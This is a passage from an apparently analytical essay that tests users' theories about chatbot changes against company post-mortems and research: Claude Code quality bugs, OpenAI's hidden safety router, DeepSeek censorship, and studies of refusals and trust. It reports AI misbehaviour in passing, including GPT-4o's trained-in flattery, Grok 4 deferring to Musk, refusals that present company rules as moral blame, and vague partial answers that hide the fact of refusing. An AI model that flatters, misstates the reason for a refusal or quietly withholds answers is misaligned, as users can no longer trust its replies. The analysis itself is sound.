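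All three faults were in the infrastructure that runs the model, which is outside the five layers because companies don't put guardrails there. The misdirected requests still reached the model the user had chosen, so this wasn't routing in the sense of a switch to another model.

The bugs also explain why some users insisted that Claude had become worse while others saw no difference. Both could have been right, because the bugs did not affect everyone equally. Anthropic calculated that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, while on Google's cloud service the same error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. The compiler fault was even more erratic. It depended on unrelated details such as whether a debugging tool was running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

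In the post-mortem that InfoQ quotes, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". The bugs are enough to explain a decline on those dates, and nobody has produced evidence of throttling, but finding three bugs doesn't rule out a fourth cause. Anthropic released code that reproduced the compiler fault, so outsiders could examine at least part of its account. InfoQ also quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who complained that the code only printed its results and was not a proper test.

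### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is the best post-mortem of 2026 for checking users' theories, because users had publicly proposed detailed ones before it appeared. Claude Code is a coding agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about it to three changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Layer | What users noticed |
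|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which governs how long the model reasons, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Scaffolding | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Scaffolding | Forgetfulness, repetition and, Anthropic believes, usage limits that ran out too fast |
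| A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words | 16 to 20 April | System prompt | Worse code |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights had not changed. The complaints were "grounded in real problems", as Willison (2026) put it, but the models were not at fault.

The most influential complaint was an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the analysis found a change in Claude's behaviour between late February and early March. Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost straight away, which the analysis linked to a fall in the amount of "thinking". On the forum Hacker News, a user called noxa, who claimed to have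 written the analysis, theorised that Anthropic had made thinking vary with server load, had hidden it from view "so no one could notice", and had been running it at about a tenth of its former depth for a month.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the same discussion under the name bcherny. He wrote that hiding the thinking was "a UI-only change" that didn't affect the reasoning. Claude had written the report from saved logs, and Cherny suggested that it had assumed no thinking took place when the thinking was only missing from the logs. But he also said that the model had set the length of its own thinking since 9 February, and that the default effort had been lowered to medium in early March.

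Some users doubted that this was the whole explanation. One called koverstreet, who saw Claude rushing to finish even on high effort, wrote, "There's been more going on than just the default to medium level thinking." Cherny asked for bug reports to find out whether there was a fault or whether this was "within variance". There was a fault, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. It affected only sessions that had been left idle, so it may not have been what koverstreet noticed, but the users were right that the company's first explanation was incomplete.

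Parts of the complaint remain unexplained. Laurenzo's analysis dates the decline from late February, before any of the three changes in the post-mortem. Only the move to letting the model choose how long to think came early enough to explain it, and Anthropic didn't include that among the causes. Other people in the discussion reported the same decline in Claude models outside Claude Code. One of them, nrds, had used a different coding tool since December with almost no changes to it, and concluded that the software around the model wasn't responsible. The comparison is sensible, but it relies on one person's impression and contradicts Anthropic's finding that the API was unaffected. That impression could be due to chance, rising expectations, or a problem that Anthropic missed.

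Anthropic's motive is less clear than in 2025, because this time one of the changes was deliberate. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it lowered the default effort knowing from its own tests that this made the model slightly less intelligent, and it told users so in a dialog box. It said it made the change because high effort sometimes made the program seem frozen and used up people's allowances. Lower effort also saves computing power, which the company was short of. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, 2026).

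None of this establishes noxa's theory that thinking varied with load. One user took a poor result at 3 a.m. UTC as a sign that peak demand was not involved, but 3 a.m. UTC is 8 p.m. in California. Anthropic could test the theory by publishing the model's average reasoning length for each hour of the day, at a fixed effort setting. Without those figures, outsiders can only say that the company had a reason to economise and that one of its changes would have had that effect.

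### DeepSeek's vanishing answers

In early 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw it start to answer questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre before the text vanished. They concluded that the app was censoring the model.

DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so people could test this without waiting for the company to explain. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and ask it the same question without the app's filter deleting the answer. If the model still refuses, with no system prompt or other filter in place, the refusal comes from its weights. People who tried this got answers to some questions that the app had blocked, but the model still declined others. Many of them, however, were running small "distilled" versions, which DeepSeek made by training other companies' models on the output of its own, so their results don't settle how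 the full model behaves.

Noels and colleagues provide more systematic evidence, though they tested an earlier model, DeepSeek V2.5, through the API rather than the app. DeepSeek and Gemini were the only models in their study that returned error messages instead of answers, and DeepSeek also refused in varied wording. Under the researchers' working assumption, this suggests both a filter and training. So users who blamed the app had found a real guardrail, but it was probably not the only one.

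The filter probably exists to comply with Chinese law. Noels and colleagues cite rules that require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and they found that DeepSeek refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about people from elsewhere. The reason for refusals that come from the model's weights is less certain. The researchers mention earlier work in which even Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese. A model can apparently learn avoidance from censored text without its developer intending it. Some refusals also occur only because the model lacks information about the person.

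Someone who looks only for refusals could also miss information that a chatbot leaves out of its answers. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, another Chinese chatbot, rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, but it more often left out accusations or achievements that most other models mentioned. The evidence for these omissions is thin, because the models agreed on what to mention for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures.

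### The verdicts

For each case, the table takes the most prominent specific theory from the time and judges its three claims separately.

| Case | Theory | Detection | Location | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | OpenAI adds words to prompts to make images more diverse | Right | Right, on the evidence of the sign tests | Right, as OpenAI had announced |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A line in the system prompt causes the flattery | Right | Wrong: training | No definite theory to judge |
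| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody instructed Grok to raise the topic, perhaps for Musk | Right | Right: system prompt | Unresolved |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI secretly instructs Grok to follow Musk | Right | Probably wrong: the model's reasoning, with help from a search tool | Unsupported |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Anthropic weakens the model when demand is high | Right | Wrong: bugs in the infrastructure | Unsupported, and Anthropic denies it |
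| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Anthropic cuts the model's thinking to match server load and hides the cut | Right | Partly right: a lower default, plus a bug and a line in the prompt | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | The app censors what the model writes | Right | Right but incomplete: probably the weights too | Plausible |

Users correctly noticed a change in every case and correctly located it about half the time. They were right about the motive mainly where the company had announced it or the law made it fairly obvious. This order is expected, since noticing a change takes only experience with the product. However, the column of correct detections does not give users' success rate.

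### Why these cases flatter the users

Companies write post-mortems about real faults that many people noticed. If users complain for a month but nothing has changed, the company usually has nothing to publish. When Willison welcomed Anthropic's account of the 2025 bugs, he quoted the company's remark that it doesn't "typically share this level of technical detail" but had done so this time because of the scale and complexity of the problem.

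Users' theories can look more accurate than they are if companies explain real changes more often than false alarms. In an invented example, users raise 100 alarms, 40 of them about a real change. Companies publish an explanation for a quarter of the real changes and none of the false alarms. Users were then right in all ten publicly explained cases, but in only 40% of cases overall. If companies also explained one in 20 of the false alarms, the public record would contain three more cases and the users' apparent success rate would fall to 77%, still nearly double the true rate.

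Some user complaints are surely false alarms, though companies are unlikely to write post-mortems about those. In the discussion of Claude Code, one user argued that people had been complaining of secret downgrades since GPT-4 without producing evidence, even though they had all their old conversations. This user blamed rising expectations after the novelty of a new model wears off.

The choice of which theory to judge can also skew the results. People discussing Claude Code blamed server load, hidden thinking, the software around the model, cost-cutting and their own expectations. With that many guesses, one will usually be right, and it is easy to pick it out afterwards. If the table had included Willison's theory of Grok 4 instead of the theory of a hidden instruction, the verdict on location would have been "right". The proportion of correct locations is therefore not a reliable estimate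 of how often ordinary users get the location right.

### Company explanations as evidence

Companies have reason to prefer the less embarrassing explanation, such as a bug rather than a secret economy measure, or a rogue employee rather than a policy. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public when it explained Claude Code's decline, and some customers had already cancelled. Nolan reports that executives first presented the changes to Claude Code as responses to users' complaints about delays and token use, and only later called them mistakes. Rivals aren't neutral either. The claim that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power came partly from OpenAI's revenue chief.

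Self-interest doesn't make a company's explanation false, but some explanations are much easier to check than others. Anthropic's account of the 25-word limit is among the easiest. Its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the results, a method called ablation. In one test, two models performed 3% worse with the limit in place. Because Anthropic published the wording, outsiders can add the same sentence to a prompt and look for the same effect. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery is detailed and plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it by retraining the model without the new reward signal. xAI's statement about the "white genocide" replies gives the time of the change and the layer where it was made, but readers have to take the rest on trust.

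Engineers can also investigate honestly and still miss a problem. After complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI's engineers looked for a cause. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on 31 October that they had found no single large issue, only smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour. In January 2026 an outside developer, johnzfitch, wrote in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the root cause was a security measure that had been in every release since 1 October. OpenAI merged a fix the day after receiving the report. The speed suggests that the bug was real, but the claim that it explains most of the earlier complaints rests mainly on the developer's word.

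An explanation that is right for one case can be wrong for another with the same symptom. Claude Code users whose allowances ran out too quickly were probably affected by the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. When Codex users reported the same problem, OpenAI found that in some cases its abuse and fraud prevention systems had wrongly limited their accounts. Those limits were false positives from a guardrail, but a user who had read Anthropic's post-mortem would have looked for a bug.

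The Decoder concluded from the Claude Code case that apparent declines in a model often turn out to be changes in the tools or infrastructure around it. Both Claude cases fit this pattern, but GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins came from training. The sample is also small, since all these faults come from two companies.

Looking for a single responsible layer can be a mistake. Grok 4's searches required a model inclined to defer to its maker, a search tool, and perhaps a sentence in the prompt that encouraged searching. A Claude Code session on 1 April 2026 could have had both the lower default effort and the reasoning bug, and its user would have seen only their combined effect. Raising the effort setting might have improved the results, making the default seem like the whole problem. To measure how much each fault contributed, an engineer would have to run the same task with neither fault,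 with each one alone and with both together, and repeat the whole set often enough to average out chance. Users can change the effort setting, but they couldn't run the full comparison because only Anthropic could switch the bug on and off.

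## The dispute over hidden model switching in ChatGPT

In late September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that a different model was writing some of their answers. OpenAI had announced more than three weeks earlier that this could happen, but users still had to work out when it happened, which model had answered and why.

Many of them had already protested to keep GPT-4o. By Wu's count, it had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. OpenAI restored it after the protests. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model. Anyone who used GPT-4o after August had to select it, which helps explain why they objected when the software overrode their choice.

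### What OpenAI announced

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) stated that the company would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations", such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The post gave no exact start date and did not mention whether users would be notified.

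On 27 September, users on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router. He said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it routed each message separately and switched only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

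The Decoder pointed out that this description was broader than "acute distress". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the first gave distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation, but a reader of the September post would reasonably have expected the router to switch models for somebody in trouble, not for a novelist writing a sad scene.

From 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company instead sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had just retrained to handle distress better. This applied when the user had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or a model that doesn't reason at length, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the retraining cut unsatisfactory responses in this area by 65% to 80%.

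Within about a week, users had learned of a router, OpenAI had changed where the router sent messages, and the default model had changed. A GPT-5 user who found ChatGPT more guarded on 5 October could have been seeing the effect of routing or of training. Reply speed was also a less useful clue to rerouting, since a rerouted message no longer had to wait for a slow reasoning model.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. According to OpenAI's help page, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that users can build. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, and estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

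### What the screen showed

*GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes some answers being labelled "GPT-5 used" while the menu still showed GPT-4o as the selected model. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or mislabelled the answers. Since August, according to The Decoder, users had been able to see which model wrote an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. People who knew where to look could therefore detect a switch after it happened, but the label didn't explain it.

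Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users couldn't turn the routing off. One complained of "a model picker that's now basically UI theater".

Asking ChatGPT which model it was, as Turley suggested, could mislead users. The router handled each message separately, so it might send an emotional message to GPT-5 and the next one, "Which model are you?", back to GPT-4o. GPT-4o could then correctly name itself, leaving the user to believe it had also written the previous answer.

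The most detailed user investigation relied on data that the app received but didn't display. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and found fields showing that an "autoswitcher" was on and that gpt-5-chat-safety had written some of the answers. These fields are strong evidence that routing was responsible, much like the status codes that developers receive.

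Lex's evidence about what triggered the router is weaker. One redirected message, "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus", is hard to read as acute distress (Nexus is Lex's name for the chatbot). In the best comparison, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router was policing personal relationships with the chatbot. But the second message added both praise and a name, and either could have made the difference. The earlier conversation could have too, if the router took it into account. Lex would have needed to send each version several times in otherwise identical chats.

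The exchanges also came from GPT-5's automatic mode, in which users expect the software to choose a model. They show that a safety router existed and sometimes reacted to harmless messages, but not how often it overrode users' choice of GPT-4o. OpenAI had published its "acute distress" explanation weeks before users found the router, so Lex's claim that it looked like an after-the-fact excuse is also doubtful.

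Other users had different theories even after Turley's confirmation. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber wrote that OpenAI's support staff had blamed a safety-routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug that the staff didn't know about. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), another user correctly suspected that GPT-5 was answering some messages, and thought OpenAI was trying to phase GPT-4o out. OpenAI did retire GPT-4o the following February, but it could have routed messages to make answers safer and retired the model for a separate reason, such as having fewer old models to maintain.

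Saving money, another natural suspicion, is a poor explanation for the first version of the router, because reasoning models usually need more computing power per answer. OpenAI also had a separate system that switched difficult questions to a reasoning model. It ended this for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A user who saw only that the model had changed could easily confuse the two kinds of switching.

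Similar disputes continued after GPT-4o was gone. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 had answered every message since 29 April 2026. In August, users in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) wrote that a small model was answering while the hover label still named GPT-5.6 Sol. One of them had found the small model's name in the app's data. If they were right, the hover label, the best on-screen clue to which model was answering, was now false.

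OpenAI's staff replied that access to some models "may be temporarily limited based on account activity" and declined to describe the checks. These limits could be a guardrail against misuse, but the staff didn't say they were, and they didn't address the label. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* gives other reasons for limited access, including a model being at capacity and the settings of a managed workspace.

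### What the Keep4o posts were about

GPT-4o's supporters campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts. Wu wrote categories and rules for sorting them, tested these on samples, and then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to sort the posts.

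The paper first discarded posts that were too vague to interpret, such as strings of hashtags, leaving 57,419 posts. It then assigned each remaining post at most one main theme and separately coded the reasons and demands in it.

| Main theme | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and users' trust in it | 8,787 | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 8,548 | 14.9% |
| Organising the campaign | 6,262 | 10.9% |
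| Users' rights and AI governance | 5,566 | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 5,439 | 9.5% |
| Routing, system configuration and safety mechanisms | 4,540 | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled removal and replacement | 3,861 | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 1,331 | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 13,085 | 22.8% |

The 7.9% probably understates how often people raised switching and safety mechanisms, because a post could mention the router while its main theme was broken trust. The coding of demands found 5,746 posts, or 10% of the total, in which users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse such interventions, or to repair their effects. Both figures cover more than routing, since Wu's category also includes changes to a model's configuration and restrictions on its behaviour. Posting was heaviest around the retirement in February, so routing may also have taken up a much larger share of the discussion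 in late September.

The most common demand, made in 12,748 posts, was for accountability, including calls for OpenAI to disclose and explain major changes. Requests for GPT-4o to stay or return appeared in 11,613 posts.

People who objected to the interventions gave fairly practical reasons. About 39% of their posts argued that the alternatives weren't good enough, and 30% mentioned the style or quality of the answers. Only 12% appealed to trust or a continuing relationship with GPT-4o, although that was the most common reason in the campaign as a whole. So the stereotype of users grieving for a companion fits the complaints about routing less well than it fits the wider campaign.

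These numbers are tentative because nobody has yet checked the coding of themes and demands against human judgement. Wu has preliminary results only for the coding of reasons. Five language models and one person independently coded 200 posts, and the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate to good, but themes could be easier or harder to code. Like the Reddit complaints, the sample also leaves out most users who were glad of the guardrail or never noticed it.

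### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many supporters of GPT-4o described its successors as cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model), and GPT-5-mini. They included o4-mini because of a configuration error but kept its results.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. One involved a person grieving a recent loss and another a lonely retiree who was coming to depend on the chatbot. Each scenario had ten scripted user messages and was run five times on each model, producing 2,100 responses. EmpathyC, an automated judge based on a language model, scored every response from 1 to 10 on six measures. The most relevant here are empathy, crisis detection (recognising danger and responding suitably) and advice safety (avoiding harmful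 advice and leaving professional matters to professionals).

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were the same. The empathy scores could easily differ this much by chance, and GPT-4o scored lowest anyway. On the other two measures, GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that, according to the judge, it should have withheld.

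The two models differed more in some scenarios than their average scores suggest. When a 17-year-old in one scenario disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini's advice score was 7.64, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users noticed a real change but described it wrongly. This is plausible. Suppose the nursing student tells ChatGPT about a dreadful week on the ward. The newer model sympathises as well as the older one, but it also asks whether the student is safe. The student may feel managed and wrongly call the newer model cold.

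If users misname what bothers them, a company may fix the wrong thing. OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer" after the first complaints, and in January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. If people were reacting to how the model handled distress, a friendlier tone wouldn't have removed the cause. Fortune reported in February, however, that GPT-4o users partly blamed additional guardrails meant to detect health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. Their explanation is quite close to what Keeman and Keeman measured.

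The researchers' account of why GPT-4o felt warmer is less convincing. They suggest that its performance varied more, so people remembered its best moments. But most of the extra variation was in crisis detection, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's. The researchers argue that o4-mini didn't inspire similar devotion because fewer people chatted with it. That may be true, but they didn't ask any users what they remembered.

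### What the empathy test missed

The test did not use the models people were arguing about. Keeman and Keeman used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI repeatedly changed the model in ChatGPT after that, including in the flattery update it withdrew in April 2025. GPT-5-mini was also a poor stand-in for GPT-4o's successors. The researchers call this small model the default for free users, but by then OpenAI had given free users GPT-5.2 Instant, and most of the people who had kept GPT-4o were paying subscribers with access to larger models. The researchers tested the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini, which came out before OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond to distress, so the test could not detect any effect of that retraining on the tone of the default model's answers.

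The researchers also gave all three models the same system prompt, which included the instruction to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". Using the same prompt is a sensible way to compare models, but a model that is cold by default may become warm when told to, so the instruction could have removed the difference that users had noticed. The setup also differed from ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt and can draw on memories of past chats.

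Empathy scores near 9 out of 10 leave little room for one model to beat another, and a statistical test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody had compared its scores with human experts' scores. But Keeman and Keeman had expected GPT-4o to win and published the opposite result, so there is little reason to suspect that they designed the test to discredit its fans.

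A bigger problem is that "warmth" could mean humour, playfulness, a familiar rhythm or a willingness to stay in character, rather than clinical empathy. A model could score 9 for comforting bereaved people and still write dull fictional characters. The user who complained in October about GPT-4o's fiction wrote that "the issue isn't about seeking empathy", but about characters losing their realism in tense scenes.

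The test is also weak evidence about the router, because a single model wrote every reply in each conversation. ChatGPT's users could get several replies from GPT-4o and then one from GPT-5. Even if the two models are equally empathetic, the sudden change of voice may feel like a rejection, especially just after the user has written something personal.

A better experiment would have former GPT-4o users rate conversations without knowing which model wrote them. Some conversations would come from GPT-4o, some from its replacement, and some would switch models halfway. Outsiders can no longer run this experiment on the GPT-4o that people missed. Wu says that OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o on 17 February 2026, and that the latest fixed version still offered in August dated from November 2024.

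## How refusals and beliefs about them affect trust

The subscribers who objected to ChatGPT's safety router had lost an answer they wanted, disliked the tone of the replacement, and believed that OpenAI had overridden their choice. A refusal can likewise lower trust because the user gets no answer, because of how it is worded, and because of what the user believes about who or what imposed it. Researchers have run useful experiments on the first two causes. The user's beliefs matter most for folk theories, but there is much less evidence about their effect.

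### Getting no answer

People may prefer even a wrong answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a chatbot's responses over 18 interactions. Some responses were correct and some were plausible but false. In four of the five versions of the experiment, the chatbot also refused to answer some questions. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the false ones, then the refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They considered the remaining answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of one that never did.

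These refusals were about a lack of knowledge, not safety. People might react worse to a safety refusal if they think a company is withholding an answer the chatbot could give, or they might accept it more readily if the danger is obvious.

There is some evidence that people trust a robot more when it refuses an unsafe instruction. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read scenes in which a robot either carried out an unsafe instruction or refused it. On a seven-point scale, their average trust rating was 2.84 for the obedient robot, 6.11 for one that refused out of concern for people, and 6.20 for one that proposed a safer alternative. But the scenes described a risk, and the readers lost nothing when the robot refused. In contrast, a nursing student who asks how much paracetamol damages the liver sees no danger in the question and still needs the number after a refusal.

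A refusal can also reassure people who are testing a chatbot. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic or unfair responses, which they did in 551 conversations. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

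According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated their trick questions as a personal audit and assumed the chatbot was reliable if it passed. A person might confirm that it won't explain how to make a bomb and then overlook a subtle social bias, though the refusal is no evidence that the chatbot is unbiased. Testing may also have had little to do with the rise in trust, and half an hour of ordinary questions to a fluent, helpful chatbot might have raised it just as much. Tolsdorf and colleagues themselves think people relied on surface cues, particularly how well the chatbot performed and how useful it seemed.

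### How much the wording matters

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on wording. In it, 480 people in the United States each saw eight requests and a chatbot's responses, 3,840 pairs in total. The requests were neutral on the surface, such as asking for classic jokes. The researchers told participants to imagine a motive for each one, either benign (compiling a light-hearted book) or malicious (finding jokes to adapt into insults). GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, using five strategies.

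The table gives the average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's regression results. The replies about paracetamol are invented examples.

| Strategy | Possible reply to the student | Satisfaction | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The dose, with an explanation | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | "Large amounts can harm the liver, and the risk varies from person to person." | 4.11 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
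| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because the information could be used for self-harm." | 2.84 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | "I can't give a dose, but I can suggest some resources on medicine safety." | 2.78 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

People disliked partial compliance far less than any other way of refusing. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, less than half as much. The same was true of frustration and the other measures. Explaining a refusal made it seem far more transparent than a direct refusal but only slightly less frustrating.

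Zheng and colleagues also asked people to rate how ethically appropriate each response was. The response strategy accounted for roughly 22% of the variation in ratings (effect size η² = 0.219), and the user's intent for roughly 0.04% (η² = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that a chatbot's behaviour shapes what people think it should do, and that companies should put more effort into wording refusals well than into detecting bad intent.

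In the paper's more detailed regression, a malicious motive lowered the appropriateness rating of a full answer by about 0.3 points but raised the rating of a direct refusal by about 1.1. Such differences almost cancelled out across the whole experiment, so the average effect of intent, 0.07 points, is easy to misread. Participants did care whether a refusal was deserved, though they cared more about how the chatbot responded.

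This also casts doubt on one of Zheng and colleagues' secondary conclusions, that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a benign one. They base this on individual terms in the regression, but those terms have to be added to a separate term for whether the response suited the motive. For direct refusals, the total gives the opposite result. People with a benign motive were less satisfied and more frustrated, and thought the refusal less appropriate. Wrongly refusing someone with a benign motive therefore seems to do more damage than correctly refusing someone with a malicious one in the same words.

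In another part of the analysis, the best predictor of satisfaction was whether the response matched the participant's expectations about how much it should disclose. This is less informative than it sounds, because each participant gave both ratings moments apart, and someone who likes a response will probably also report that it met their expectations.

The experiment did not measure trust directly. The closest measures were perceived transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again. Participants were also playing a role, and the researchers could not check how faithfully they kept to it.

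### Refusals that don't look like refusals

Partial compliance has another problem as a way to maintain trust. The researchers define it as a deliberately vague answer with no statement that the chatbot is refusing. Yet participants rated it the most transparent of the four refusal strategies, slightly ahead of the one that openly gave a reason. The student who reads that large amounts can harm the liver may not realise the chatbot has withheld a number, and may even think no reliable number exists.

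People may resent a refusal more if they only discover it later, as the backlash against a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 suggests. Each participant saw partial compliance in only one exchange, so the experiment couldn't measure that reaction. Developers don't seem to be moving towards partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models used it less often than other kinds of refusal. The reward models that companies use to score answers during training often ranked it last.

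*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how refusals affect people over a longer period. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health workers, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the workers. One user thought that soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, could feel gentler to newcomers. With experience, though, she had learned to recognise the boilerplate inside apparently normal replies. She called it "camouflaged" and complained that it "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". She had come to prefer hard refusals because she could at least tell when they happened.

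This is one person's account, but it describes a problem that researchers would miss in a single-exchange experiment. Once users know that some ordinary-looking replies are refusals, they suspect every vague reply of being one.

Explanations may also lose their effect with repetition. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, giving a reason made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which even explanations that misrepresented how a system worked increased people's trust in it. A chatbot that invents a reason for a classifier's decision might therefore gain as much trust as one that gives the correct reason, at least until someone checks whether the reason is true.

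### Wording that assigns blame

The wording of a refusal can also suggest who is responsible for it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into how people justify saying no. "I can't" puts the responsibility on the speaker's limitations, "I'm not allowed to" on an outside authority, and "that would be wrong" on the person who asked.

The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and 77% of the responses were refusals written by the model. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% claimed the model couldn't comply. Newer models apologised less. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4%.

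If this pattern extends to false positives, an innocent user will usually read that the request was wrong, and seldom that a company rule forbids it, even if such a rule is the real cause. A model following its system prompt can present the instruction as a moral judgement, and the user may then believe the chatbot disapproves of them.

In a further 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the researchers received only an error. Li and colleagues call this "a maximally bare refusal", since it isn't even in the model's voice. The error contains no moral judgement, but it gives the user no reason. The researchers did not test how any of these wordings affect trust.

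The people Tang and colleagues interviewed took refusals as blame. One remembered feeling ashamed when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. She preferred the companion app Replika, which she said apologised that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". That message blames the software instead of the user, but it could be misleading if the company has decided that its chatbot should avoid the topic.

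### Beliefs about who refused

Some of these users also had theories about where the guardrails were. One thought a hard refusal was "clearly different from the main system" and called it "corporate". This user recalled asking about the ritual use of a prayer when "suddenly the safety model pops up" with a message that it couldn't break curses. Whether or not a separate model wrote that reply, the user distinguished the chatbot they liked from a company mechanism that had interrupted it.

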